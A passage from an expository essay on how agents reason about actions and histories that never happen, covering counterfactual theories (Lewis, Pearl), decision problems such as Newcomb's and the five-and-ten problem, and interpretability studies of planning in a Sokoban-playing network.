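The agent can also ask about a history *h′* that didn't happen. It then consults only the hypotheses compatible with both *h* and *h′*. It is easy to say that your hand would have burned if you had held it in the fire, because every well-tested hypothesis predicts this. Nobody knows what would have happened without gravity, because nobody has tested any of the relevant hypotheses. An intermediate case is whether saving the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 would have averted the financial crisis, since some rules that fit past crises suggest that it would have and others suggest that it wouldn't.

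If the answer is certain, meaning that no hypothesis with positive weight allows any other outcome, the agent can treat the answer as something it has observed and discard every hypothesis that conflicts with it. The theorem is that doing so leaves the agent's predictions unchanged.

Suppose the robot took a left-hand door yesterday and wonders about the right-hand one, which had no sign. Three hypotheses have survived: "right-hand doors open on stairs", with weight 5, "doors without a sign open on stairs", with weight 3, and "right-hand doors are safe", with weight 0. The first two agree on stairs, so the robot records "right-hand door, stairs" and deletes the third. Today it faces another right-hand door without a sign. The hypotheses that predict stairs had a total weight of 8 before the robot recorded its answer, and they still do. The proof shows that this holds in general, because any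 hypothesis that conflicts with the recorded answer must already have had zero weight, or the answer would not have been certain.

Di Tillio and colleagues call the agent in their theorem logically omniscient. It has thought of every possible hypothesis before it starts, and its weights already contain everything it knows about them. Observations can eliminate hypotheses, but they can't make the agent revise the weights. This requirement is weaker than the usual Bayesian one, under which all the weight goes to single, complete states. A Bayesian of that kind can't answer the question about yesterday's door, because no single state includes both histories.

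Real reasoners are not omniscient. They may notice a regularity only after they have worked out what would have happened, and they can test their assumptions by checking whether these give sensible answers about cases that never occurred. The paper compares its theorem to Gerhard Gentzen's result in logic that anything provable using an intermediate claim is also provable without it. Mathematicians still use intermediate claims because they would never find most of their proofs without them. A bounded agent might similarly benefit from working out yesterday's fall, which would fit the results of Ruth Byrne's experiments.

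An agent can also gain by adding assumptions, as statisticians do when they estimate missing data. But people may fill in what would have happened in a way that suits political opinions they already hold, and then cite the result as evidence for those opinions.

The theorem does not apply to the use of possibilities in planning. Di Tillio and colleagues write that deciding whether to cross a road requires beliefs such as "if I cross in front of the car, I will get hit". On their account, many of the counterfactual beliefs that people have later were formed for decisions like this one and kept afterwards. An ideal agent might still need to record the fall before choosing a door, even if it could delete that record once it had docked.

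### "Either I don't do it, or this happens"

An agent may also need only a simpler kind of "if" before it chooses. Philosophers often say that choosing requires counterfactuals, which the standard theory explains by comparing possible worlds for similarity. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that an agent can use the material conditional, the simplest conditional in logic. Read this way, "if I take action *a*, the outcome will be *x*" means only "either I don't take action *a*, or the outcome will be *x*", so it is true whenever its "if" part is false.

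In his main example, Bob wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel. The right tap has a "c" on it and the left tap has no label. Bob thinks the "c" means "cold", but he is in Italy, where it stands for *caldo*, "hot". There are four possible worlds:

| World | Left tap | Right tap | Bob turns | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | cold | hot | left | cold water |
| β | hot | cold | left | hot water |
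| γ | hot | cold | right | cold water |
| δ | cold | hot | right | hot water |

Bob is sure that the left tap is the hot one, so he considers only worlds β and γ. In both, either he doesn't turn the left tap or he gets hot water, and either he doesn't turn the right tap or he gets cold water. He therefore believes both conditionals, turns the left tap, and gets cold water.

This account doesn't use similarity between worlds, but it still uses representations of situations that are not actual. Bob never considered the actual world, α, so both of the situations he compared were merely possible. Bonanno also assumes a function that gives an outcome for every combination of action and plumbing, including combinations that never occur. He has simplified the logic of the agent's "if" sentences.

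The account also assumes that the agent considers it possible that it will take each of the available actions. Without this assumption, the conditionals become useless. Once Bob is certain he will turn the left tap, he must accept both "if I turn the right tap, I will get hot water" and "if I turn the right tap, the hotel will collapse", because he believes the "if" part is false.

A card game in the same paper has this feature. Pete can keep $1,000 or play for double or nothing, and he can see that he holds the lowest card. One observer has seen only the opponent's card, trusts Pete not to play a losing hand, and writes "if Pete plays, he will win". Another has seen both cards and writes "if Pete plays, he will lose". When Pete quits, both sentences are true as material conditionals, but only the second would have been useful to him.

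To avoid such trouble, Bonanno describes the agent's beliefs before it has made up its mind. After the choice, "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water" merely restates what Bob believed earlier. This works as long as he learns nothing new, but Di Tillio and colleagues give an example in which someone does. John studies for an exam instead of going to a party, and then fails. We now think it more likely that he would also have failed if he had gone to the party. That belief is new, so it can't restate what anyone thought before the exam.

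### Conditioning on an act that will not happen

A similar proposal replaces the conditional with a conditional probability. To evaluate the right door, the robot asks how probable a fall is given that it opens that door:

*P*(fall given right) = *P*(right and fall) ÷ *P*(right)

If the robot gives a 10% probability to opening the right door and a 9% probability to opening it and falling, the probability that it falls if it opens the right door is 0.09 ÷ 0.10 = 90%. But if the robot has worked out that it will certainly open the left door, both of the initial probabilities are zero. Since 0 ÷ 0 is undefined, the robot loses its reason for avoiding the stairs once it is certain that it will avoid them.

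Tiny probabilities also cause trouble. The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* discusses a case from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. Suppose she is sure that, without a ray, she would take the $1. She could then take the $100 only because of a ray, so given that she takes it, she expects to be $900 poorer. She therefore takes the $1, and she does so because she was sure she would.

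The post avoids this by comparing the attempts she could make. Let *p* be the probability of a ray. If she tries for the $100, she can expect 100(1 − *p*) + (1 − 1,000)*p* = 100 − 1,099*p* dollars. If she tries for the $1, she can expect (1 − *p*) + (100 − 1,000)*p* = 1 − 901*p* dollars. Trying for the $100 is better whenever *p* is below one half. But the calculation requires an expected result for both attempts, and she will make only one.

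Bonanno follows several philosophers who refuse to give an agent any probabilities for its own current choice. In his model the agent has probabilities only for the environment, and these must be the same whichever action it considers. Another way to avoid a zero probability is to give every option some chance, for instance by having the agent choose at random one time in a thousand, but in the corridor that would sometimes send the robot down the stairs.

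The philosopher Alan Hájek rejects the division as a definition and treats conditional probability as basic. The robot can then store "90% chance of a fall, given the right door" even if it is certain that it will go left. This avoids dividing by zero, but only by telling the robot what to expect from an act it knows it won't perform, which is the kind of information this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

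### Deciding as finding out which world is actual

*Decisions are not about changing the world* also proposes, more radically, that physics leaves no room for an agent to change the world by deciding. It compares people to passengers who watch new landscapes come into view and believe they are driving. On this view, when people feel they are making a choice, they are learning which of several possible worlds is the actual one.

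The post recommends listing the possible worlds and their payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An open box holds $1,000. If the predictor is never wrong, you get $1,000,000 in the world where you take only the closed box and $1,000 in the world where you take both. There is no world in which you take both and get $1,001,000, so the post treats the problem as trivial.

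The post treats two exact copies of one reasoner in the same way. Each copy can cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector would get $1,001,000. Because the copies reason identically, the post rules out any world in which they act differently, just as it would rule out a world in which 1 = 2.

The post denies that agents have real alternatives, but its method lists at least two worlds, only one of which is actual. Its author accepts this, and says in the discussion that possible worlds are in the observer's mind. The view therefore denies that the possible and the actual are equally real, but it still uses representations of what doesn't happen.

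Listing the worlds may also not be enough for an agent to decide what to do. In one of the post's examples, an absent-minded driver passes two identical junctions and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The post lists these outcomes as three worlds. But a driver who always does the same thing at both junctions can never get the 4, since he would have to drive on at the first and turn off at the second.

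He can do better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability *q* at each junction, his expected payoff is 4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*², which has a maximum of 4/3 at *q* = 2/3. To find the best *q*, he has to work out what each policy would lead to, and the list of worlds doesn't contain that information.

One commenter asked how an agent would enumerate the worlds, and called this an open problem. The author replied that the post only describes which worlds have which payoffs and doesn't propose a way of making decisions. If so, the post isn't an alternative to the planner, which has to produce the choice.

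*Learning can be deciding* makes a related point, that an agent can sometimes learn what will happen only by deciding what to do. For example, how warm this room will be in ten minutes depends on whether I open the windows or turn on the air conditioning. I can't work this out from a thermometer and a weather forecast alone, because I have to decide what to do first. This seems right, and it is a difficulty for the passenger comparison, since a passenger can learn where the car is going without affecting its route.

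### Two ways to avoid an incoherent world

A robot that has read its own program faces a harder version of the problem. Jessica Taylor, writing on LessWrong, imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. It still thinks it could have taken Y. But then A would have had to return Y, and a fixed program can't return a different result from the same input. "If A had returned Y" is a counterpossible, and people who study this problem call the imagined world a logical counterfactual. Taylor thinks nobody has given a good account of such worlds and suggests two ways to do without them.

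Taylor calls one of them counterfactual nonrealism. On this view there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it gets, and there is no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. While the robot is still choosing, it doesn't know which action it will take, so it can use material conditionals much as Bob does. Afterwards it knows it didn't take Y, and the conditionals about Y are true merely because their "if" part is false. An observer with a faster computer may already know what the robot will do while the robot is still choosing, so conditionals that the robot can use may be useless to the observer. Taylor sees this as the view's main weakness, because it makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another acted well.

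The other suggestion is to let the source code vary. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible series of observations. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, its policy would have been different, and so would its code, so it would have read B instead of A. This imagined world contains no contradiction, but the suggestion makes what the robot sees now depend on its whole policy, including what it would do later. The past would also have to be different, because the robot's programmers must have written B.

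A commenter thought this could lead to bad decisions. Suppose a robot has learned over many trials that going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that would go right despite this experience. The most probable world containing such a program might be very different from ours, and going right might give 100 there. The robot would then go right and get 5 instead of 10.

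Taylor replied that the alternative is even stranger, because it requires imagining that a program which always picks the best option outputs "right" after it has calculated that left is best. Taylor thought it easier to imagine that the robot was never such a program. This is a fair answer about coherence, but the commenter was worried about payoffs, and a coherent imagined world can still be a bad guide to what will happen in the actual one. Taylor preferred the second suggestion but said it was not yet a worked-out theory.

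In both versions, the robot considers an action it doesn't take. The nonrealist robot does so only until it has chosen. The other robot represents more nonactual things than the ordinary planner does, including a different program and a different history behind it.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

All these arguments concern what an agent needs in principle. Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about what a sufficiently capable agent must contain, no matter how its designers built or trained it.

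The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. It also assumes that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and that each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. In the theorem, a world model is an approximation of all these probabilities.

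The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. Goals can have several steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then return to the charger", and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so if δ = 0.1, the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as an ideal agent.

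Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then work out each probability with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if *n* = 50, and about 0.03 if *n* = 500. Even for an agent that is only a tenth as successful as an ideal one (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.07 if the agent maintains that success rate for goals of depth 1,000. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the error could be 0.02, twice the probability itself.

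The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. We ask the robot to push it ten times and to commit, through its actions, to making the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. An ideal robot therefore switches at 7, which tells us that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. More pushes narrow the range. A less than ideal robot may switch a little early or late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

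An agent does not need such representations if every goal has to be achieved by its very next action. It can act perfectly if it knows only which action is most likely to work. For example, a robot that always pushes the better of two doors doesn't have to know whether that door opens on 51% or 99% of pushes. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover even partial information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

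They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to settings where the agent can't see the whole state.

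The theorem doesn't show that a world model in this sense represents particular situations that never happen. In the experiment, a complete model consists of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, most of them zero. Some of them are about actions that the agent may never take, but they are general facts, like the times in a railway timetable. A timetable contains all the information needed to work out that someone on the 9:15 would miss her connection, even if nobody has worked it out and no line of the timetable is about her.

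The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table that maps goals and histories to actions would meet the theorem's conditions as well as any planner. We could query it about the sticky door and recover the 70%, even though no line in the table describes a door opening. So the theorem doesn't rule out a table-driven agent, but it does show that neither a person nor a process of trial and error could have filled in a good enough table without putting the information about the world into it.

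This is still a stronger result than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. As Richens and colleagues explain, that theorem shows only that the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way, so a controller that always did the same thing would count as a model. People also still use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to video generators, learned simulators and even plain policies.

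The recovered probabilities are also not enough to answer every question about what would happen. Suppose the dock light and the door lock always change together. The probabilities are the same whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light, but a robot needs to know which to predict what would happen if somebody unscrewed the bulb. According to Richens and colleagues, agents need such causal knowledge to cope with changed environments, though not to pursue new goals in the same one.

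### Plans inside a Sokoban player

To find out whether an agent represents particular situations, researchers have to look inside it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and reward. Its designers gave it no planner and no component for predicting the results of its actions, but they let it run three rounds of internal computation before every move.

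The researchers first looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. For every square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict its own future moves.

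These are mostly predictions of moves that the network goes on to make, so by themselves they are evidence that it represents the actual future. The network's revisions are more relevant here, because the routes it drops describe pushes that never happen. In some games the probes showed the network planning a direct route for a box, then switching to a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. In others it reassigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the plans became more accurate during the wait.

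The network also acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short route. They then altered its internal numbers to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point the first step toward the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. Random changes of the same size had this effect in at most 34% of either kind of level.

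In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of a network of the same design and found the plans without using probes. Groups of numbers, which they call path channels, each stand for a direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will go that way. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from one step to the next lowered the network's success rate by 58%, while erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 11%.

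Their clearest example is a level with two equally good routes for one box, either down then right or right then down. At first both routes are active in the network. Within a couple of steps the slightly stronger one suppresses the other, and the player follows it. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. So for a short time the network represents two incompatible futures in the same format, only one of which occurs.

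The network also has parts of a model of the game. Its connections extend a route square by square, forward from a box and backward from a target. A wall produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase it. The network thus represents a particular dead end and then rejects it, which goes beyond the general probabilities in the theorem.

The network's way of choosing is less like the corridor robot's, because it doesn't score each finished route and pick the one with the highest score. It usually takes a short route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the player take the longer of two routes. They think the values in the path channels act somewhat like scores for individual moves. But the agent can represent alternatives and choose one without comparing complete descriptions of how each would turn out.

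Planning helps in Sokoban because some mistakes only show up many moves later. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning with a different network design and with a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether other kinds of agents would learn to plan in other environments.

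## How "would" is worked out, and why the actual situation comes first

The planner's label "reachable" and Pereboom's account of deliberation both depend on the word "would". Most people who have tried to explain the word start from the actual situation, change something in it, and ask what follows. If they are right, the possible and the actual don't have the same status. Someone can log the robot's docking without mentioning a fall, but nobody can work out the fall without knowing where the stairs actually are.

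The hard part is deciding which facts to change and which to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1947, with a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only because the match is dry and there is oxygen in the room, so we have to keep those facts. We can't keep everything except the fact that nobody struck the match, because we would then also keep the fact that it didn't light. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking it. But the obvious definition of these is the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, which explains one "would" by another.

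### The nearest worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed the rule that most philosophers now start from. "If *A* were so, *C* would be so" is true if *C* holds in all the nearest possible worlds where *A* holds. Lewis's version also covers cases with no nearest world. For example, however close we come to a world where the corridor is longer than ten metres, there is a closer one where it is longer by a little less. In his version, the sentence is true if either

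- no accessible world contains *A*, or
- some accessible world with both *A* and *C* is nearer than any with *A* but not *C*.

"Accessible" means possible in whatever sense is relevant.

This rule explains why adding a detail can reverse the answer. If the robot opened the right door, it would break a wheel. If it opened the right door and somebody had put a mattress at the foot of the stairs, it would not. Both sentences can be true, because worlds with a mattress are further away than worlds without one. Some philosophers instead require *C* to hold in every accessible world with *A*, and say such reversals happen because the set of accessible worlds changes. The debate is still open, but these philosophers also need to say which worlds to add when the context changes, and several of them use similarity to do it.

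The actual situation comes first because Lewis and others require every world to be nearer to itself than any other world is. If *A* is actually true, the nearest world where *A* is true is therefore the actual one, and we only have to check whether *C* is true here. The same condition applies to every world, so someone in a world where the robot fell would measure nearness from there. The condition gives priority to whichever world someone asks the question in, but it doesn't imply that this world is special in any other way.

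What makes one world nearer than another? Lewis first proposed overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a case about President Nixon, who had a button that would launch nuclear missiles but never pressed it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking:

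1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

Both of Fine's worlds can match ours exactly until just before Nixon presses the button, and both need a small violation of the laws of nature to make him press it. The peaceful world needs a second violation to cause the short circuit. Even then, it resembles ours only approximately, because the press leaves traces, such as Nixon's memory of it. The world with the war is therefore nearer. In effect, the nearest world shares our past until shortly before the change and obeys our laws afterwards.

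When the ranking is applied to the robot, the corridor, the stairs and the battery stay as they are until a tiny violation of law in the processor opens the right door, and gravity then acts as usual. A deterministic world with the right door open must differ from ours in its laws or in its whole past, so Lewis accepts a small difference in the laws. According to the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a 2023 theory by Gallow avoids this choice by holding that if you had acted differently, no law would have been violated and the universe would have begun in the same way. The blogger isn't convinced, because in a deterministic world the laws and the beginning together rule out the other act, so no possible world contains all three.

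Keeping the past fixed matters for safety as well as for grammar. Frank Jackson described a thrill-seeking friend on the edge of a roof who has no wish to die. We can say that if she had jumped, she would have been killed, or that she would have put up a net first. Philosophers call the second claim "backtracking" because it revises the past to explain the jump. Both claims are reasonable in conversation, but an agent that used the second to evaluate a jump might jump without a net.

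Suppose someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" seems true, but Lewis's ranking has trouble explaining why. We have to hold fixed the fact that the coin landed heads, even though the toss came after your decision, and Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. Michael Morreau has also used Arrow's theorem, a result about combining voters' rankings, to argue that every method of combining different kinds of similarity into one has problems.

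*Counterfactual Worlds* (Brast-McKie, 2025) presents a theory that removes similarity, the vaguest part of Lewis's account. The theory builds possible worlds from states, times and the possible transitions between states, which are nearly the same materials a planner uses. It compares worlds at a single time, ignoring their past and future, and a computer program implements it. We still have to begin with the state of some world at the time of the change.

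### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, replaced nearness with equations. In his models, each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes. It works in one direction only, so a barometer's reading depends on the weather but the weather does not depend on the reading. To find what would have happened, Pearl goes through three steps:

1. Infer the background. Use what actually happened to work out the influences that the model leaves unexplained.
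2. Intervene. Set the variable in the "if" part to its new value and disconnect it from its usual causes.
3. Predict. Compute everything that depends on it, using the background from the first step.

Suppose *Y* is the number of minutes by which the robot finishes its daily round early. *X* is 1 if it started with a full battery and 0 if it did not. *U* stands for everything else, such as how crowded the corridors are, and averages 0. The equation is

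*Y* = 2*X* + *U*

Yesterday the robot started with a full battery and finished five minutes early, so *X* = 1 and *Y* = 5. Then *U* = 5 − 2 = 3, so factors other than the battery account for three of those minutes. If we set *X* to 0 and keep *U* at 3, we get *Y* = 3, so the robot would still have finished three minutes early without a full battery. If we knew nothing about yesterday, our best forecast of *Y* for a round with *X* set to 0 would be 0.

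The same calculation can be written in one line as new *Y* = actual *Y* + 2 × (new *X* − actual *X*) = 5 + 2 × (0 − 1) = 3. The actual outcome, 5, is one of the inputs.

The intervention step differs from learning a new fact. *Decision theory*, the post where Salamon turned to Pearl's models, gives an example in which the season affects whether a day is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. Learning that a day was sunny gives you some evidence that it was summer. But to work out how many people would have come had last Wednesday been sunny, you set the weather by hand and leave your opinion about the season unchanged. Salamon's version of the method has no separate step for inferring the background. Pearl's first step does this, so if a festival had filled the beach last Wednesday despite the rain, you would keep the festival when you imagine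 the day as sunny.

Pearl's method also handles the coin. Your bet doesn't affect how the coin lands, so we infer heads from what happened, change only the bet, and conclude that you would have won. Before the toss, the right forecast was a 50% chance of winning.

### Is it just prediction with other inputs?

Commenters on LessWrong often reply that prediction and counterfactual reasoning share one mechanism. A model calculates an output from an input in the same way whether the input describes something that will happen or something that might have happened. One commenter concluded that an agent with a predictive model needs almost nothing else to reason about counterfactuals.

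The reply is right about Pearl's last step. The forecast uses 2 × 0 + 0 and the counterfactual uses 2 × 0 + 3, and the same arithmetic unit could do both without any mark to tell them apart. But the 3 came from a record of yesterday, and a robot that mixed up its records with its imagined rounds would infer the wrong background.

Two models can make the same forecasts but differ on what would have happened. Suppose a gate has a red button and a blue button, and each press flips a hidden fair coin. Gate A opens on heads, whichever button the robot presses. Gate B opens on heads if the robot presses red, and on tails if it presses blue. With either button, each gate opens half the time. As long as the coin stays hidden, no number of trials will show the robot which gate it is facing, and it doesn't need to know this to forecast the result of the next press.

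Now the robot presses red and the gate opens. Whichever gate it is, the coin must have landed heads. If the robot had pressed blue, gate A would have opened and gate B would have stayed shut. So even a perfect forecaster can be unable to answer a counterfactual question, because the answer depends on how individual outcomes come about, not only on how often they occur.

This weakens the reply less in the case of planning. Before the robot presses anything, it only needs to know what pressing each button would probably lead to, and the prediction is the same for both gates. The actual situation matters here as the plan's starting point. The robot, or someone judging it, needs the extra information when asking whether yesterday's choice was a mistake.

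### Three places to intervene

An agent that conditions on its own act, instead of intervening, can lose a lot of money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a trading program that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the program a letter asking for $100 million and explaining the whole setup, but only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse.

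Given that it pays, the program can infer that there is no scandal, so it expects to lose $100 million. Given that it refuses, it can infer that there is one, so it expects to lose $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying does not prevent a scandal. Such a program receives the letter 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, including the rare scandals. A program that refuses loses only $0.6 million on average. Intervening gives the right answer here because the scandal does not depend on the payment.

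But the agent still has to decide which variable stands for its choice. Salamon lists three candidates: its act, its innards (the physical circuitry between its senses and its movements), and the output of its algorithm, understood as a mathematical object that other machines might also compute. In Newcomb's problem, where an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, an agent that uses its act as the variable chooses differently from one that uses either of the other two.

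Suppose the agent intervenes on its act. The predictor has already filled or not filled the closed box, so the probability *p* that it is full stays the same whatever the agent does. Taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars, which is $1,000 more for every value of *p*.

If the agent intervenes on its innards, the prediction changes too, because the predictor scanned them. The closed box is then full if the innards lead the agent to take one box and empty if they lead it to take both. The prediction also changes if the agent intervenes on the output of its algorithm, because the predictor ran that algorithm to make its prediction.

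| The agent intervenes on | Value of the closed box alone | Value of both boxes | It takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| its act | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 | both |
| its innards | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | the closed box |
| its algorithm's output | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | the closed box |

The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. If it is right with probability *r*, the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000*r* and both boxes are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *r*). One box is better whenever *r* is above 0.5005.

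A prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs shows the difference between changing a program's innards and changing its algorithm's output. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program can scan the other, so changing one program's act or innards has no effect on the other. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. But if both programs are instances of one algorithm, changing its output changes both acts, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

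Correlation alone is not enough to justify taking one box. A commenter under Salamon's post imagined a predictor that looks only at the colour of a dot on your forehead. A red dot has always gone with a brain disorder that makes people take one box, and people without the disorder have always taken both. The commenter thought all three kinds of agent would take both boxes, because changing your choice, however you describe it, would not change the dot's colour.

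The right answer to Newcomb's problem is still disputed. Agents that intervene on their algorithm's output end up richer, which Soares and Fallenstein regard as the test of a good decision. They acknowledge that many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy, since your act has no effect on what the copy does. Asking which imagined situation is possible doesn't settle the question either, because both are impossible. An agent that changes only its act has to consider one copy cooperating while the other defects, and an agent that changes its algorithm's output has to consider a fixed computation having a result it doesn't have.

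### Suppositions that cannot be true

Lewis's rule makes all counterpossibles (conditionals with an impossible "if" part) true. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square equal in area to a circle using only ruler and compass, which mathematicians later proved impossible. Since he succeeds in no possible world, "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" counts as true. So does "if the robot's program had returned 'right', the robot would have flown", given that a fixed program with fixed inputs cannot return anything other than what it did.

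Some philosophers accept that every counterpossible is true, and Timothy Williamson argues that counterpossibles only seem false because we judge them by a rule of thumb that usually works. Others add impossible worlds to the theory and apply the nearest-world rule to those as well. They then have to say which of two impossible worlds is nearer, and whether an impossible world can be nearer than a possible one. A philosopher of language may be able to accept that every counterpossible is true, but a planner can't use such a theory, because it would give every untaken action every possible payoff.

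*Can elves and vampires have dark skin?* (2025), an article on the University of Warsaw's science site, Serwis Naukowy UW, describes a different approach by the philosopher Maciej Sendłak. His Dependence Account is a single theory of possible and impossible suppositions. On this account, we accept "if a whale were a fish, it would have gills" and reject "if a whale were a fish, it would have wings" because of how being a fish is actually connected to having gills. The actual situation therefore comes first even when the "if" part could not be true. The account gives sensible answers about the robot, because the robot's position actually depends on which door it opens, but a programmer would still need a method for finding these dependencies.

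### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, tried to derive useful counterpossibles from ordinary logic. His post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a world program that calls an agent program and returns a payoff. The agent can read the code of both, so it has no uncertainty about the facts. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns *a*, the world returns *u*", and then returns the *a* with the highest *u*.

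In Newcomb's problem, the world program puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the agent returns 1 (take one box) and nothing if it returns 2 (take both). The agent can easily prove from this code, without looking at its own, that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to $1,000. It returns 1, so the "if" part of the statement about returning 2 is false.

The agent can prove only one payoff for returning 2, the $1,000 in the world program, even though a false "if" part makes a material conditional true whatever comes after it. A commenter explained why. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for 2, it could prove that returning 2 leads to a contradiction, and since anything follows from a contradiction, it could also prove that returning 2 leads to a billion dollars. It would then return 2. But then its proof system would have proved a contradiction from something true,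 which a consistent system can't do. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a follow-up post, adds that the results of untaken actions therefore look to the agent like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, although they are not.

This ingenious argument shows less than it seems to. It ignores the limit on proof length, and the proof of a contradiction may be too long for the agent to find. Another commenter pointed out that it gives no further sense in which the world *would* have returned $1,000. The commenter also imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an agent that relies on a module to give probabilities for statements about what each action leads to. If the module gives 99% to both "action 1 leads to 1" and "action 2 leads to 5", the agent takes action 2 and gets 995 less than it could have. Both statements are still true. The first means "if the agent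 takes action 1, it gets 1", which counts as true because the agent doesn't take action 1.

### The five-and-ten problem

The same trouble can arise without a bad module. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 note or a $10 note. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses a simple version. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 to a lower one. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof, and the $10 if it runs out of time. Its actual payoff is the value of the note it takes.

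It seems there can be no such proof. Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *P*, short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. The "if" part of the second half is therefore false, which makes the second half true.
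5. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent can prove this from its own code and the world's.
6. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*.
7. The agent therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the $5.

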